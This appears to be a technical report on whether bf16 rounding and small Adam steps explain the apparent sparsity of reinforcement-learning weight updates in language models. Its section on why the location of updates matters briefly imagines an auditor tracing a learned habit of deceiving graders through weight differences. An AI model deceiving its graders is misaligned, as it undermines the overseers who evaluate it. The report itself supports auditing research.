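# Measurement artifacts in locating reinforcement-learning updates from weight differences

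## How weight changes are stored, updated and compared

A large language model computes its output using several billion stored numbers, called weights, which training changes. Many developers publish a model both before and after a stage of training, so anyone can download the two versions and subtract one's weights from the other's, entry by entry. Researchers study the result, called the weight difference, to find out which parts of the network the training changed.

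The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 8B on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and published the weights after each training stage, the last of which was reinforcement learning. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared the weights before and after that last stage and found 79% of them identical to the bit. By this report's calculation, that means more than six billion of the model's eight billion weight differences are zero. By contrast, in Olmo 3, another model family from the same institute, stages in which a model learns by imitating examples left about 1% of the weights unchanged.

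The natural reading, that reinforcement learning altered a fifth of the network and left the rest alone, assumes that a zero in the subtraction means training did not change that weight. Whether this assumption holds depends on how computers store weights and how training updates them.

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning starts from a model that can already write fluent answers. The model samples answers to a prompt, and a scoring rule gives each answer a reward. For a mathematics problem, the rule might be a program that checks the final number. Training then moves the weights in the direction of the average of (R − b) ∇ log π(y|x), where R is the reward, b is a baseline, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y given prompt x. This makes answers more probable if their reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. The two dominant algorithms differ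 in how they set the baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization) typically learns it with a value function, a separate predictor of reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to the same prompt, uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, and divides R − b by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

DPO (direct preference optimization) is a related method that needs no sampling during training. It trains on a fixed dataset of answer pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, count DPO as reinforcement learning, so figures for "reinforcement learning" in this literature often include it.

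Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given example answers. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the example is a target, whereas a sampled answer in reinforcement learning gets a single score. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same group, stresses this difference. It also stresses that online reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current output, while supervised examples may come from anywhere. Developers also usually run reinforcement learning with smaller steps, which will matter a good deal.

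### Counting the changes

For a model with n weights,

update sparsity = 1 − (number of changed entries) / n

so Tülu 3's last stage has an update sparsity of 0.79, or 79%. The update mask records the positions as well: it holds a 1 for every weight that changed and a 0 for every weight that did not. Anyone who makes a localization claim, meaning a claim that training changed a particular, limited part of the weights, needs the mask. The sparsity alone gives only its size.

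Both definitions need a rule for what counts as "changed", and researchers have used different ones. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) treat two values as equal when they differ by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that a fixed tolerance is unreliable and use a relative one that amounts to exact equality of the stored bits. The choice of tolerance can greatly affect the measured sparsity. For Tülu 3 8B's DPO stage, sparsity is 81.4% with a tolerance of 0.00001 and 76.0% with one a thousand times finer. For a mathematics model that its developers trained with PPO, the same two tolerances give 80.8% and 52.5%, so the measured share of weights that training changed rises from about a fifth to nearly half.

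The measured difference also depends on which two versions of the weights are compared. Comparing the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the last shows the total effect of a training stage, while comparing the weights before and after one optimizer step shows the effect of that step. Papers report both results as "sparsity", and readers easily mistake one for the other. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, cover both with one formula, the share of weights that are identical at step t and step t + k. Setting k to 1 gives the sparsity of a single step, and setting it to the length of the run gives the sparsity of the whole run.

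The share of weights that agree depends heavily on k. Miahi and Belilovsky measured about 99% agreement between neighbouring steps, across five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights. For a model trained with PRIME, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, Mukherjee and colleagues found 77% agreement between the start and the end of training. They also compared neighbouring checkpoints among 21 saved during training, and found about 93% agreement.

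These figures are consistent with one another, but none can be calculated from the others. Four hundred steps that each change 1% of the weights could change every weight four times or the same 1% of weights 400 times (this report's arithmetic). A weight that increases in one step and returns to its original value in a later one counts as changed in both step-to-step comparisons, but as unchanged when the first and last weights are compared.

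### The bf16 format

Developers run and publish most language models in bf16, a 16-bit number format. *ZipCCL* (2026), a paper on compressing the traffic between training machines, lists Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral among the models that use it. One of the 16 bits holds the sign, eight hold an exponent, and seven hold a fraction. The value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

where "1.fraction" is a binary number between 1 and 2. The older 32-bit format, fp32, has the same eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The appeal of bf16, according to *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019), is that it covers the same range as fp32 and converts to and from it simply. What it gives up is resolution.

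Seven fraction bits allow 128 values between one power of two and the next. The gap between neighbouring values, the spacing, therefore grows with the size of the number. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give it for a weight w as

spacing = 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. This comes to roughly 1/128 of the weight.

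*Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) examines a 1.5-billion-weight model whose transformer-block weights have a median size near 0.025. The base-2 logarithm of 0.025 is about −5.3, which rounds down to −6, so the spacing between adjacent BF16 values is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. At 1.0 the logarithm is 0 and the spacing is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.0078.

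The rounding threshold is the net movement a weight needs before its bf16 value changes, and it equals half the spacing between adjacent bf16 values. It is about 0.000061 for a weight of 0.025 and about 0.0039 for a weight of 1.0. A weight moving down from exactly 1.0 needs only half as much, because the spacing halves below each power of two. These thresholds apply when training starts from a bf16 checkpoint, since every weight then starts exactly on a bf16 value, midway between two rounding boundaries unless it is a power of two.

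bf16 stores 0.000001 quite accurately, but adding 0.000001 to a weight of 0.025 leaves the weight unchanged, because the sum is far closer to the old value than to the next one up. The spacing between bf16 values also explains the complaint about fixed tolerances. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring values are less than 0.00001 apart (the report's own arithmetic), so Mukherjee and colleagues' looser rule misses a small weight that moved to the next value.

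### Master weights, and what the optimizer does to them

If training stored the weights only in bf16, an update below the threshold would be lost, and the next step would start from the same value. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) describes the standard remedy, then for fp16, another 16-bit format. The optimizer updates a master copy of the weights kept in fp32, and each iteration uses a fresh 16-bit copy made from it. On a Mandarin speech model, this matched ordinary fp32 training, while updating the 16-bit weights directly reduced accuracy by 80% in relative terms.

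In most current reinforcement-learning software, the optimizer updates fp32 master weights, and the model computes with a rounded bf16 copy of them. Shiromani describes one common exception, in which a user loads a model in bf16 and the trainer updates those weights directly, without master weights, so small steps are permanently lost.

The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a step. The simplest is SGD, stochastic gradient descent:

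θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Here θₜ is the weight at step t, gₜ is its gradient (how steeply the training loss rises as the weight increases, estimated on the current batch), and η is the learning rate, a small number the developer picks. Each weight moves in proportion to its own gradient.

Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

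vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The first average, mₜ, tracks the gradient, and vₜ tracks its square. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade; PyTorch, a widely used training library, sets them to 0.9 and 0.999 by default. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and Adam corrects them by using m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ). The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Because Adam divides the averaged gradient by its recent typical size, a step is usually close to η in size whether the gradient is large or small. Most developers use AdamW, a variant that also shrinks each weight slightly at every step.

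### One update, from gradient to saved file

Suppose a weight starts at 0.0250244, the bf16 value closest to 0.025. Its neighbours in bf16 are 0.0249023 and 0.0251465. The learning rate is 0.000001, a common setting in reinforcement learning. A single update then runs as follows (the figures for this weight are the report's own arithmetic):

1. The model generates answers with the bf16 copy, and the trainer works out the gradient with bf16 weights too. Rounding enters here, since the multiplications take bf16 inputs, but it only blurs the gradient slightly. A small gradient stays small and rarely becomes zero.
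2. Adam turns the gradient into a step of about 0.000001 and applies it to the master weight, which moves to, say, 0.0250254. Near this value fp32 has a spacing of about 0.000000002, so the step registers in full.
3. The software rounds the master weight to the nearest bf16 value to make the new copy. That value is still 0.0250244. **This is the rounding that hides the update.** The copy has not changed, though the master weight has.
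4. The copy goes back to generating answers, and the cycle repeats. If later steps push the same way, the master weight eventually passes the midpoint at about 0.0250854, dozens of steps on, and the copy jumps a full spacing at once.
5. At the end the developer saves a checkpoint, usually in bf16. Any movement that the master weight has accumulated below the threshold does not reach the published file.

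Gao and Gao looked at six open-source frameworks (verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, slime, prime-rl and AReaL), and all of them make the copy in step 3 by rounding to the nearest value.

Shiromani trained a one-billion-weight Olmo 2 model twice with its published DPO recipe, keeping fp32 master weights and rounding the results to bf16 at the end. After rounding, 47.8% of the weights in one run and 47.9% in the other matched their starting values, compared with 47.9% in the developer's released file.

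A zero in the difference between two published checkpoints can mean that the weight never moved, that it moved and came back, or that its master weight moved but stopped short of the threshold. Published files do not include the master weights needed to tell which case applies. The nonzero entries are also coarse. In the example above, a net movement of 0.000060 appears as zero, and one of 0.000062 appears as 0.000122.

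### Why the location matters

An auditor who suspects that reinforcement learning taught a model some unwanted habit, such as deceiving the people who grade its answers, could use a trustworthy update mask to confine the search to the changed weights. The auditor could then restore some of those weights to their old values and see whether the habit goes away. Researchers already use weight differences for similar purposes. Shiromani points to work by Hopkins, Khullar and Roger, who amplify these differences to extract secrets that a model has learned.

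All this assumes that the mask shows where training acted. If many of the zeros come from rounding, the mask partly reflects which weights were small enough for a small step to register, and the auditor may search in the wrong place.

Researchers have explained the zeros in weight differences in three ways. In 2025 Mukherjee and colleagues largely took them as evidence that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork, 5% to 30% of the weights, and leaves the rest effectively unchanged. Zhu and colleagues hold that the structure of the pretrained model steers the updates toward certain regions, whatever the data or algorithm, and that bf16 makes this bias look like sparsity. Miahi and Belilovsky argue that nearly every weight receives a gradient, but that at the learning rates used in reinforcement learning, most of Adam's steps are too small to change a bf16 value.

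## The view that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork

The main evidence for a real subnetwork comes from a survey that Mukherjee and colleagues released in May 2025. They compared ten models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share weights, before and after reinforcement learning, using their usual tolerance of 0.00001. The models' developers had used seven training methods: PPO, GRPO, DPO, PRIME, ORPO, KTO and SimPO. PRIME rewards the steps of an answer as well as its result. ORPO, KTO and SimPO, like DPO, learn from a fixed set of judged answers.

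| Method | Model after training | Trains on its own fresh answers | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | no | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | no | 95.2% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | yes | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | yes | 86.0% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B (ORPO beta) | no | 76.9% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | no | 96.0% |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B | no | 81.2% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | yes | 80.8% |
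| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | no | 86.5% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | yes | 77.0% |

The share of weights left unchanged runs from 68.5% to 96.0%, so the paper puts the subnetwork at 5% to 30%. The appendix includes one model well outside that range, a second ORPO version of Mistral 7B with 53.2% unchanged. It also gives 76.4% for the SimPO model in the table and 86.5% for a related model, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

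Even so, the pattern is hard to attribute to one laboratory's practices, because several groups trained these models on different data and for different purposes. In the most striking case, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. Afterward, 86.0% of the weights still matched their starting values.

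By contrast, Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and Eurus-2 7B. They used the same tolerance and bf16 format for both kinds of training, so the format alone cannot explain the difference. This is the best argument for their view. Its weakness is that developers usually take larger steps in supervised fine-tuning, and a survey of models trained by others cannot control for step size.

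### Where the changes lie

If reinforcement learning had changed only a few layers, those layers would show dense changes and the others none. Mukherjee and colleagues checked each layer and matrix of a DPO model and a PRIME model and found similar sparsity almost everywhere. The exception is the normalization layers, which hardly changed. These are small sets of weights that rescale the signals passing between the large matrices.

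That exception may have little to do with reinforcement learning. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of merging trained models, found that normalization layers were almost unchanged after supervised fine-tuning too. Normalization weights usually start pretraining at 1. The rounding threshold for a weight that stays near 1 is 64 times that for a weight of 0.025 (this report's arithmetic), so a small step is less likely to change the stored value under any training method.

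Mukherjee and colleagues also computed the rank of the weight difference for each matrix, which is the number of independent directions it contains. If training had changed only a fifth of a square matrix's columns, for instance, the rank of the difference could not exceed a fifth of the maximum. In four models, the average rank was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. The changes are therefore scattered, and Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a small set of weights spans almost the whole space open to each matrix. They contrast this with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that forces the update to have a low rank.

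However, rank does little to distinguish a subnetwork from an artifact. Nonzero entries scattered across a large matrix almost always give it nearly full rank, whatever their cause. Rank also counts weak and strong directions equally. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) also measured each direction's strength in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*. In DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained with reinforcement learning, the 16 strongest directions in a typical matrix's update hold about 20% of its squared size. They mainly studied on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades every token. For one distilled model, they rebuilt the update from the strongest 1% of its directions, rescaled it to the original size, and recovered the full gain in reasoning.

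### Sparsity during a training run

Mukherjee and colleagues had intermediate checkpoints for one PRIME run. The share of weights that still matched the starting model fell during training, then levelled off at about 80%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps and ended at 86.0%, so they conjecture that the length of training matters mainly early on. They acknowledge that every model in the survey might be severely undertrained, but think this is less likely.

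They also used the checkpoints to group the weights by how each one changed during training. In this run, 72% never changed, 8% changed and then returned to their starting values, and 20% changed and stayed changed. By this report's calculation, more than a quarter of the weights that visibly changed returned to their starting values.

A fixed subnetwork would produce such a plateau, because once all its weights have moved, no others will. But rounding can also flatten the curve. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 in their own PRIME training. At that rate, a weight of 0.025 that Adam pushed the same way at every step would cross the rounding threshold after about 120 steps. If the pushes were in random directions, the weight would typically need about 15,000 steps (again this report's arithmetic), and the PRIME run had fewer than 400. Weights pushed in a steady direction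 would thus show up as changed early, and the rest would hardly show up, even though Adam moved them at every step.

Wu and colleagues tracked sparsity through PPO training of two other models, with 1 and 4 billion weights. They describe a gradual fall and mention no plateau.

### From zeros to a subnetwork

The argument of Mukherjee and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. After reinforcement learning, most stored weights match their starting values to within 0.00001.
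2. Nothing in the training asked for this. The developers left every weight free to move and added no penalty on the number of changes.
3. The usual restraints on reinforcement learning do not explain it either. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model's outputs from drifting away from those of a reference model. In a GRPO experiment, sparsity was 69.8% with this penalty and 68.8% without it.
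4. The pattern recurs across seven algorithms and several model families, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning lacks it. The authors therefore call it "intrinsic to RL training rather than a result of design artifacts".
5. The unchanged weights are inert, and the changed ones form a subnetwork that does the learning. Two further findings support this step: separate runs change overlapping sets of weights, and training only the changed weights gives nearly the same model.

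The comparison of stored files and the absence of a sparsity penalty hold however a zero difference is interpreted, but calling the sparsity "intrinsic" requires more evidence. Its recurrence across algorithms excludes causes that differ between the runs, but it could still come from a cause they share. All the models in the survey are in bf16, and developers of such models commonly use Adam with a small learning rate. If those conditions turn small weight changes into zeros, the zeros will recur across algorithms too. The paper also attributes the sparsity mainly to training data that resembles what the model already writes, which is a property of the data rather than of reinforcement learning itself.

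The claim that the unchanged weights are inert depends entirely on the assumption that a zero difference means no learning signal arrived. The paper makes the same assumption when it describes 72% of the weights in the PRIME run as "untouched" throughout training. The caption of a figure comparing checkpoints refers to "accumulated gradients", and where 7% of the weights differ between neighbouring checkpoints, the appendix counts 7% as having received a nonzero gradient. But these differences were measured in the bf16 copy, not in the master weights. The PRIME checkpoints show only that 72% of the weights never differed by more than 0.00001 in any saved version.

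### How others have used the claim

Two months after the survey appeared, Balashov (2025) restated its findings and conjecture almost point for point in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*. The paper is weak as a replication because its test scores and overlap figures match the original to the decimal, while some of its sparsity figures conflict with one another. For Eurus-2 7B, a table gives 95.2% of weights unchanged and the text gives 82% to 87%. The paper also wrongly expands GRPO as "Gated PPO". Balashov states the assumption about gradients more strongly than the survey does, writing that reinforcement learning zeroes out the gradients for most weights, but concedes in the limitations that "unchanged" depends on a threshold and that at very high precision every weight might be said to move slightly.

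Other researchers have built tools on the claim. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, wanted to combine three agents trained from the same 7-billion-weight model. They used the 0.00001 tolerance to make an update mask for each agent. When a weight had changed in two or more agents, they averaged the changes. When it had changed in only one, they kept that change and sometimes enlarged it. They labelled positions that had changed in none of the agents "No Knowledge". Sparsity varied widely across the masks. The coding agent differed from the starting model in 3.2% of its weights, the tool-using agent in 46.2% and the long-memory agent in 54.3%.

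In June 2026, Wu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of models using the same tolerance. Reinforcement learning left 46.5% to 85.7% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 2.3% to 60.4% unchanged. Reinforcement learning generally changed fewer weights, but the ranges overlap. Wu and colleagues treat the sparsity as real and attribute failed merges to it. When they averaged two 7-billion-weight reinforcement-learning models, the merged model scored 63.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the two original models had a mean score of 76.3%. Their method, which resolves conflicts in favour of the more sensitive weight and preserves the sparsity, raised the merged model's score to 70.8%, still below the 71.5% that the base model scores without any reinforcement learning.

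These results don't show why the differences are zero, because a merging method works on the stored differences whatever their origin. Nor do results from systems that save bandwidth by sending only changed weights from the training machines to the machines that generate answers. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes one such system, in which about 1% of the weights change per step. The paper states that this figure counts changes in the bf16 copy and leaves out smaller fp32 updates. The system still saves bandwidth, because the generating machines run on the bf16 copy.

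Yu and colleagues are similarly careful in their wording, referring to "visible" sparsity and changes "at checkpoint precision", and they extend the pattern to on-policy distillation. Seven distilled models left 63.7% to 83.0% of their weights unchanged. Among the reinforcement-learning comparison models, DeepScaleR left 77.9% unchanged, but JustRL, trained from the same starting model, left only 34.7%. JustRL's total weight difference was also much larger, at about 0.50% of the size of the original weights, against 0.07% for DeepScaleR. So reinforcement learning does not guarantee a sparse update, and in this pair the model whose weights moved less overall had the sparser update.

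### What the original group now holds

In February 2026, *Do We Need Adam?*, by Mukherjee and colleagues, attributed the observed sparsity to many updates being close to zero and to rounding that suppresses these small updates. According to the paper, the gradients would be very unlikely to be sparse with unlimited precision. The group had not tested precision as a candidate cause in 2025. In the 2026 paper, they still kept the 0.00001 tolerance and concluded that reinforcement learning operates in "a surprisingly low-dimensional subspace".

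The concession changes what the view has to explain. If most weights receive small updates rather than none, why are those updates so small? Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offered an answer in September. For each weight θᵢ they define a sensitivity, the diagonal Fisher information:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²

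The average runs over answers that the model itself writes. Fᵢ is small when a slight change in the weight barely alters the probability of those answers. For reinforcement learning, they prove that the expected gradient gᵢ satisfies

|gᵢ| ≤ √(average variance of the reward per prompt) × √Fᵢ

If the reward is 0 or 1, the first factor is at most 0.5 (this report's calculation), so a weight with low sensitivity has a small expected gradient whatever the task rewards. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, the most sensitive 1% of weights included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

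This claim is narrower and better founded than the one from 2025. It concerns gradients, which were measured directly, and needs no assumption about zeros in a file. But a small gradient means a small step only under SGD; under Adam, a weight with a tiny gradient can move about as far as any other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound applies to one moment in training, and that extending it to accumulated changes would require accounting for the optimizer and the learning rate.

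They have also qualified the idea of a single subnetwork, writing that the sparse subset that supports learning "need not be unique". *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and argues that even random sparse subsets suffice. Zhang and colleagues do not fully explain how architecture and pretraining determine which weights are insensitive. Zhu and colleagues look for the cause in the structure of the pretrained model.

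## The view that sparsity is the trace of a bias set by the pretrained model

Zhu and colleagues accept that many of the zeros conceal small movements, but they do not think rounding alone explains the pattern. In their account, the zeros imprecisely reflect a real bias, set by the pretrained model, toward updates in certain regions of its weight matrices.

The researchers compared 15 pairs of published models. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, against 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. A higher learning rate removed most of the sparsity, so the researchers rejected the idea that the unchanged weights had received no gradient. But separate runs from the same starting model changed overlapping sets of weights, often in stripes along rows or columns, which they thought rounding alone could not produce.

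An early version for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, *Why RL Updates Look Sparse*, called the preference an "implicit compass". Zhu and colleagues posted the full paper on 11 November 2025, and no revised version seems to have followed. The full paper's theory has three parts, which they call gates: a limit on the size of each step, a steering effect from the pretrained weights, and rounding.

### A limit on the size of each step

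The first gate concerns how much one training step changes the model's answers, as measured by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Zhu and colleagues argue that this divergence stays small in on-policy training because a model that learns from answers it has just generated mostly adjusts the probabilities of text it already writes, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull it toward text it would rarely produce.

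To turn a limit on outputs into a limit on weights, they use the Fisher information matrix F, which records how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the weights. Its diagonal entries are the sensitivities Fᵢ that Zhang and colleagues used. For a small step Δ,

KL divergence ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

Suppose the divergence is at most K, and F has a curvature of at least μ in every direction the update can take. Then, to a close approximation for small K,

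√(ΔᵀFΔ) ≤ √(2K) and ‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the summed squares of all the weight changes. In words, if every possible movement of the weights would disturb the outputs noticeably, and the outputs hardly changed, then the weights cannot have moved far.

Many developers now train without an explicit KL penalty. In that case, the paper relies on clipping to limit the divergence. Clipping is a rule in PPO-style algorithms based on the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. If it keeps every ratio within ε of 1, the divergence per step is of order ε². This is an idealization, because in practice clipping only removes the incentive to push a ratio further out. Zhu and colleagues also tracked the divergence during a run without the penalty, using DAPO, a relative of GRPO, and found that it rose steadily but stayed bounded.

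The theorem's weak point is μ, which Zhu and colleagues do not estimate because they consider measuring curvature directly too computationally demanding in models that write long chains of reasoning. With K = 0.0001, the step can be no longer than 0.014 if μ = 1, but the limit rises to 14 if μ = 0.000001, which would hardly constrain anything (this report's arithmetic). The theorem also assumes there are no directions with zero curvature, although some exist. For example, if one matrix applies a rotation and the next undoes it, the outputs stay exactly the same, however large the rotation.

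The limit is also per step, so thousands of small steps can still add up to a large movement if they point the same way. The paper's longest run had more than 3,000 steps.

### From size to location

Zhu and colleagues concede that the first gate "does not specify where the update lands". The second gate is meant to supply the location, and it relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

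W = UΣVᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in the matrix's input space, and the matching column of U is a direction in its output space. The matrix maps the input direction to the output direction, scaled by the matching entry of Σ, the singular value σ. The directions with the largest singular values are called dominant or principal, and the full list of singular values is called the matrix's spectrum.

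A theorem that Per-Åke Wedin published in 1972 limits how far an update ΔW can rotate the space spanned by the k strongest directions. As the paper states it,

sin(largest angle of rotation) ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / γₖ, with γₖ = σₖ − σₖ₊₁

Here ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the update, and γₖ is the gap between the last direction included and the first one left out. The inequality is accurate when the update is much smaller than the gap. With a gap of 0.1 and an update of 0.01, the rotation is at most about 6 degrees. With a gap of 0.01, the same update could rotate the space by any angle (this report's arithmetic). A companion result limits the change in any singular value to ‖ΔW‖₂. Zhu and colleagues substitute the first gate's limit for the size of the update and conclude that reinforcement learning must largely preserve the structure of the pretrained matrix.

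That conclusion is about distance. The update enters these inequalities only through its size, so a random matrix of the same size would satisfy them equally well, and so would an update from supervised fine-tuning. **The bounds limit how far the weights can move, but they do not imply where the weights move.**

The Fisher inequality contains some information about direction. For the same K, a step can be ten times as long in a direction with a curvature of 1 as in one with a curvature of 100. But the inequality only limits the step, while the gradient drives it. The gradient tends to favour sensitive weights, because Zhang and colleagues proved that the upper bound on a weight's expected gradient is lower for less sensitive weights. Adam then evens out the step sizes, which weakens this preference but does not create one for insensitive weights. By this report's own reasoning, the claim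 that a KL limit "naturally favors" directions of low curvature is a hypothesis that needs measurements to support it.

The link between dominant directions and high curvature is also indirect. Zhu and colleagues infer it from earlier experiments in which disturbing the principal weights sharply damaged reasoning. *GCPO* (2026), a study of instability in reinforcement learning, gives some further support. Deliberately increasing the overlap between updates and the dominant directions lowered accuracy, and a larger increase lowered it further. The overlap also spikes during ordinary training, often shortly before accuracy drops. So reinforcement learning sometimes moves the weights along the dominant directions, even where the total update over a whole run suggests that it avoids them.

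### Rounding as the last stage

The third gate is the rounding threshold. Zhu and colleagues apply it to each step separately, although with fp32 master weights only the net movement across steps matters. They say that precision amplifies the sparsity but does not cause the bias, and note that their training software keeps its optimizer states in fp32.

The point about fp32 shows less than the paper suggests. It rules out the permanent loss of small steps, but their total can still end up below the threshold. Because the threshold grows with the size of the weight, an update mask could look selective even if the second gate did nothing. The paper's spectral measurements are more useful here because they account for how much the weights changed as well as which ones changed.

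### The spectral measurements

Zhu and colleagues used two measures. Principal angles compare the space spanned by a matrix's k strongest directions before and after training, with 0 degrees meaning no rotation:

cos θᵢ = i-th singular value of (U₀,ₖᵀ U₊,ₖ)

where the subscripts 0 and + mark the weights before and after. They did the same for V. Spectral drift is the change in the singular values relative to their original size:

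drift = ‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖ / ‖σ(W₀)‖

The Qwen3-8B comparison used a standard pipeline of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The Qwen3-14B comparison was better because other researchers had applied the two methods separately to the same base model and matched the results on mathematics. In both cases, reinforcement learning rotated the dominant directions only slightly and left the singular values almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning caused much larger rotations and drift. A 1.5-billion-parameter model remained similarly stable through more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

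In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements on their own Qwen3-8B models and found the same ordering. They computed the principal angles from one representative layer.

| Training | Starting point | Weights unchanged | Principal angles | Spectral drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | base model | 8.1% | rising above 10° | about 10⁻³ |
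| On-policy distillation | fine-tuned model | 51.6% | around 1° | about 10⁻⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | fine-tuned model | 77.2% | below 0.5° | about 10⁻⁵ |

Zhu and colleagues also examined six agents trained for tasks such as web research, software engineering and online shopping, along with two versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on human preferences with DPO and SimPO. All eight models had nearly unchanged spectra and small rotations. The researchers take this as evidence that the bias extends well beyond mathematics and code.

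The preference-trained models fit the measurements better than they fit the theory, because the argument about on-policy steps does not cover DPO and SimPO, which learn from fixed pairs of answers. SimPO also does not use a reference model to limit how far its outputs shift. If these models show the same signature, the cause may be more general, such as a small total update.

### The confound of update size

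Wedin's bound limits how far an update can rotate the dominant directions, and the limit is lower for smaller updates, whatever produced them. Comparing a small update from reinforcement learning with a large one from supervised fine-tuning therefore cannot show that reinforcement learning avoids those directions.

Reinforcement learning updates are often much smaller than those from supervised fine-tuning. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) studied 12 chains of published models and measured each update by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Where reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, its update was 0.004 to 0.17 times the size of the two stages combined, so supervised fine-tuning moved the weights roughly 6 to 250 times as far (this report's arithmetic). Preference training updates can be similarly small. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline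 Reasoning Training* (2026) describes a DPO update with a norm 13 times smaller than that of the update it was compared with.

For small updates in a fixed direction, angles and drift both shrink roughly in proportion to the update's norm. Shen and colleagues measured gaps of at least 20-fold in angle and about 100-fold in drift, which fall within the range of update sizes that Qi and colleagues found. Size alone could plausibly explain these gaps, although the two groups studied different models. The norms that Shen and colleagues reported show that on-policy distillation moved the weights farther than reinforcement learning did, and it also produced larger angles. The matched pair on Qwen3-14B does not rule out this explanation, because models with equal mathematics scores need not have updates of the same size.

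As a simple control for Earth-observation models, *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) replaced each fine-tuning update with random numbers scaled to the same norm and measured how much of the dominant subspace survived. In attention layers, the preservation score was about 0.67 for the random updates and 0.39 for the real ones, so fine-tuning had rotated the dominant directions more than its size implied. No one appears to have published this control for the principal angles of language models after reinforcement learning, or compared those angles with the ones after supervised fine-tuning at equal norm.

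### Comparisons that allow for size

The closest substitute for singular values comes from the theory's lead author, in *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, July 2026). *ISO* examined whether reinforcement learning preserves the spectrum more than a random update would. Sagnik Mukherjee, the first author of the 2025 survey that proposed the subnetwork view, was a co-author.

A random update barely changes the singular values. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but to first order only 4,096 independent directions of change affect its spectrum. A random update therefore puts about 1/4,096 of its squared norm there. *ISO* divides the share in an actual update by this expected share:

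score = (d_out × d_in / q) × ‖diag(U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀)‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

where d_out and d_in are the matrix's dimensions and q is the smaller of them. The norm of the update cancels out. A random direction scores 1 on average, and an update that actively avoids changing the spectrum scores well below 1.

For the 1.5-billion-weight model trained with more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, average scores ranged from 1.02 to 1.35 across matrix types. Scores for a separate run on Qwen3-4B also stayed near 1. For the supervised stage that preceded the 1.5-billion-weight model's reinforcement learning, scores were between 89 and 1,364.

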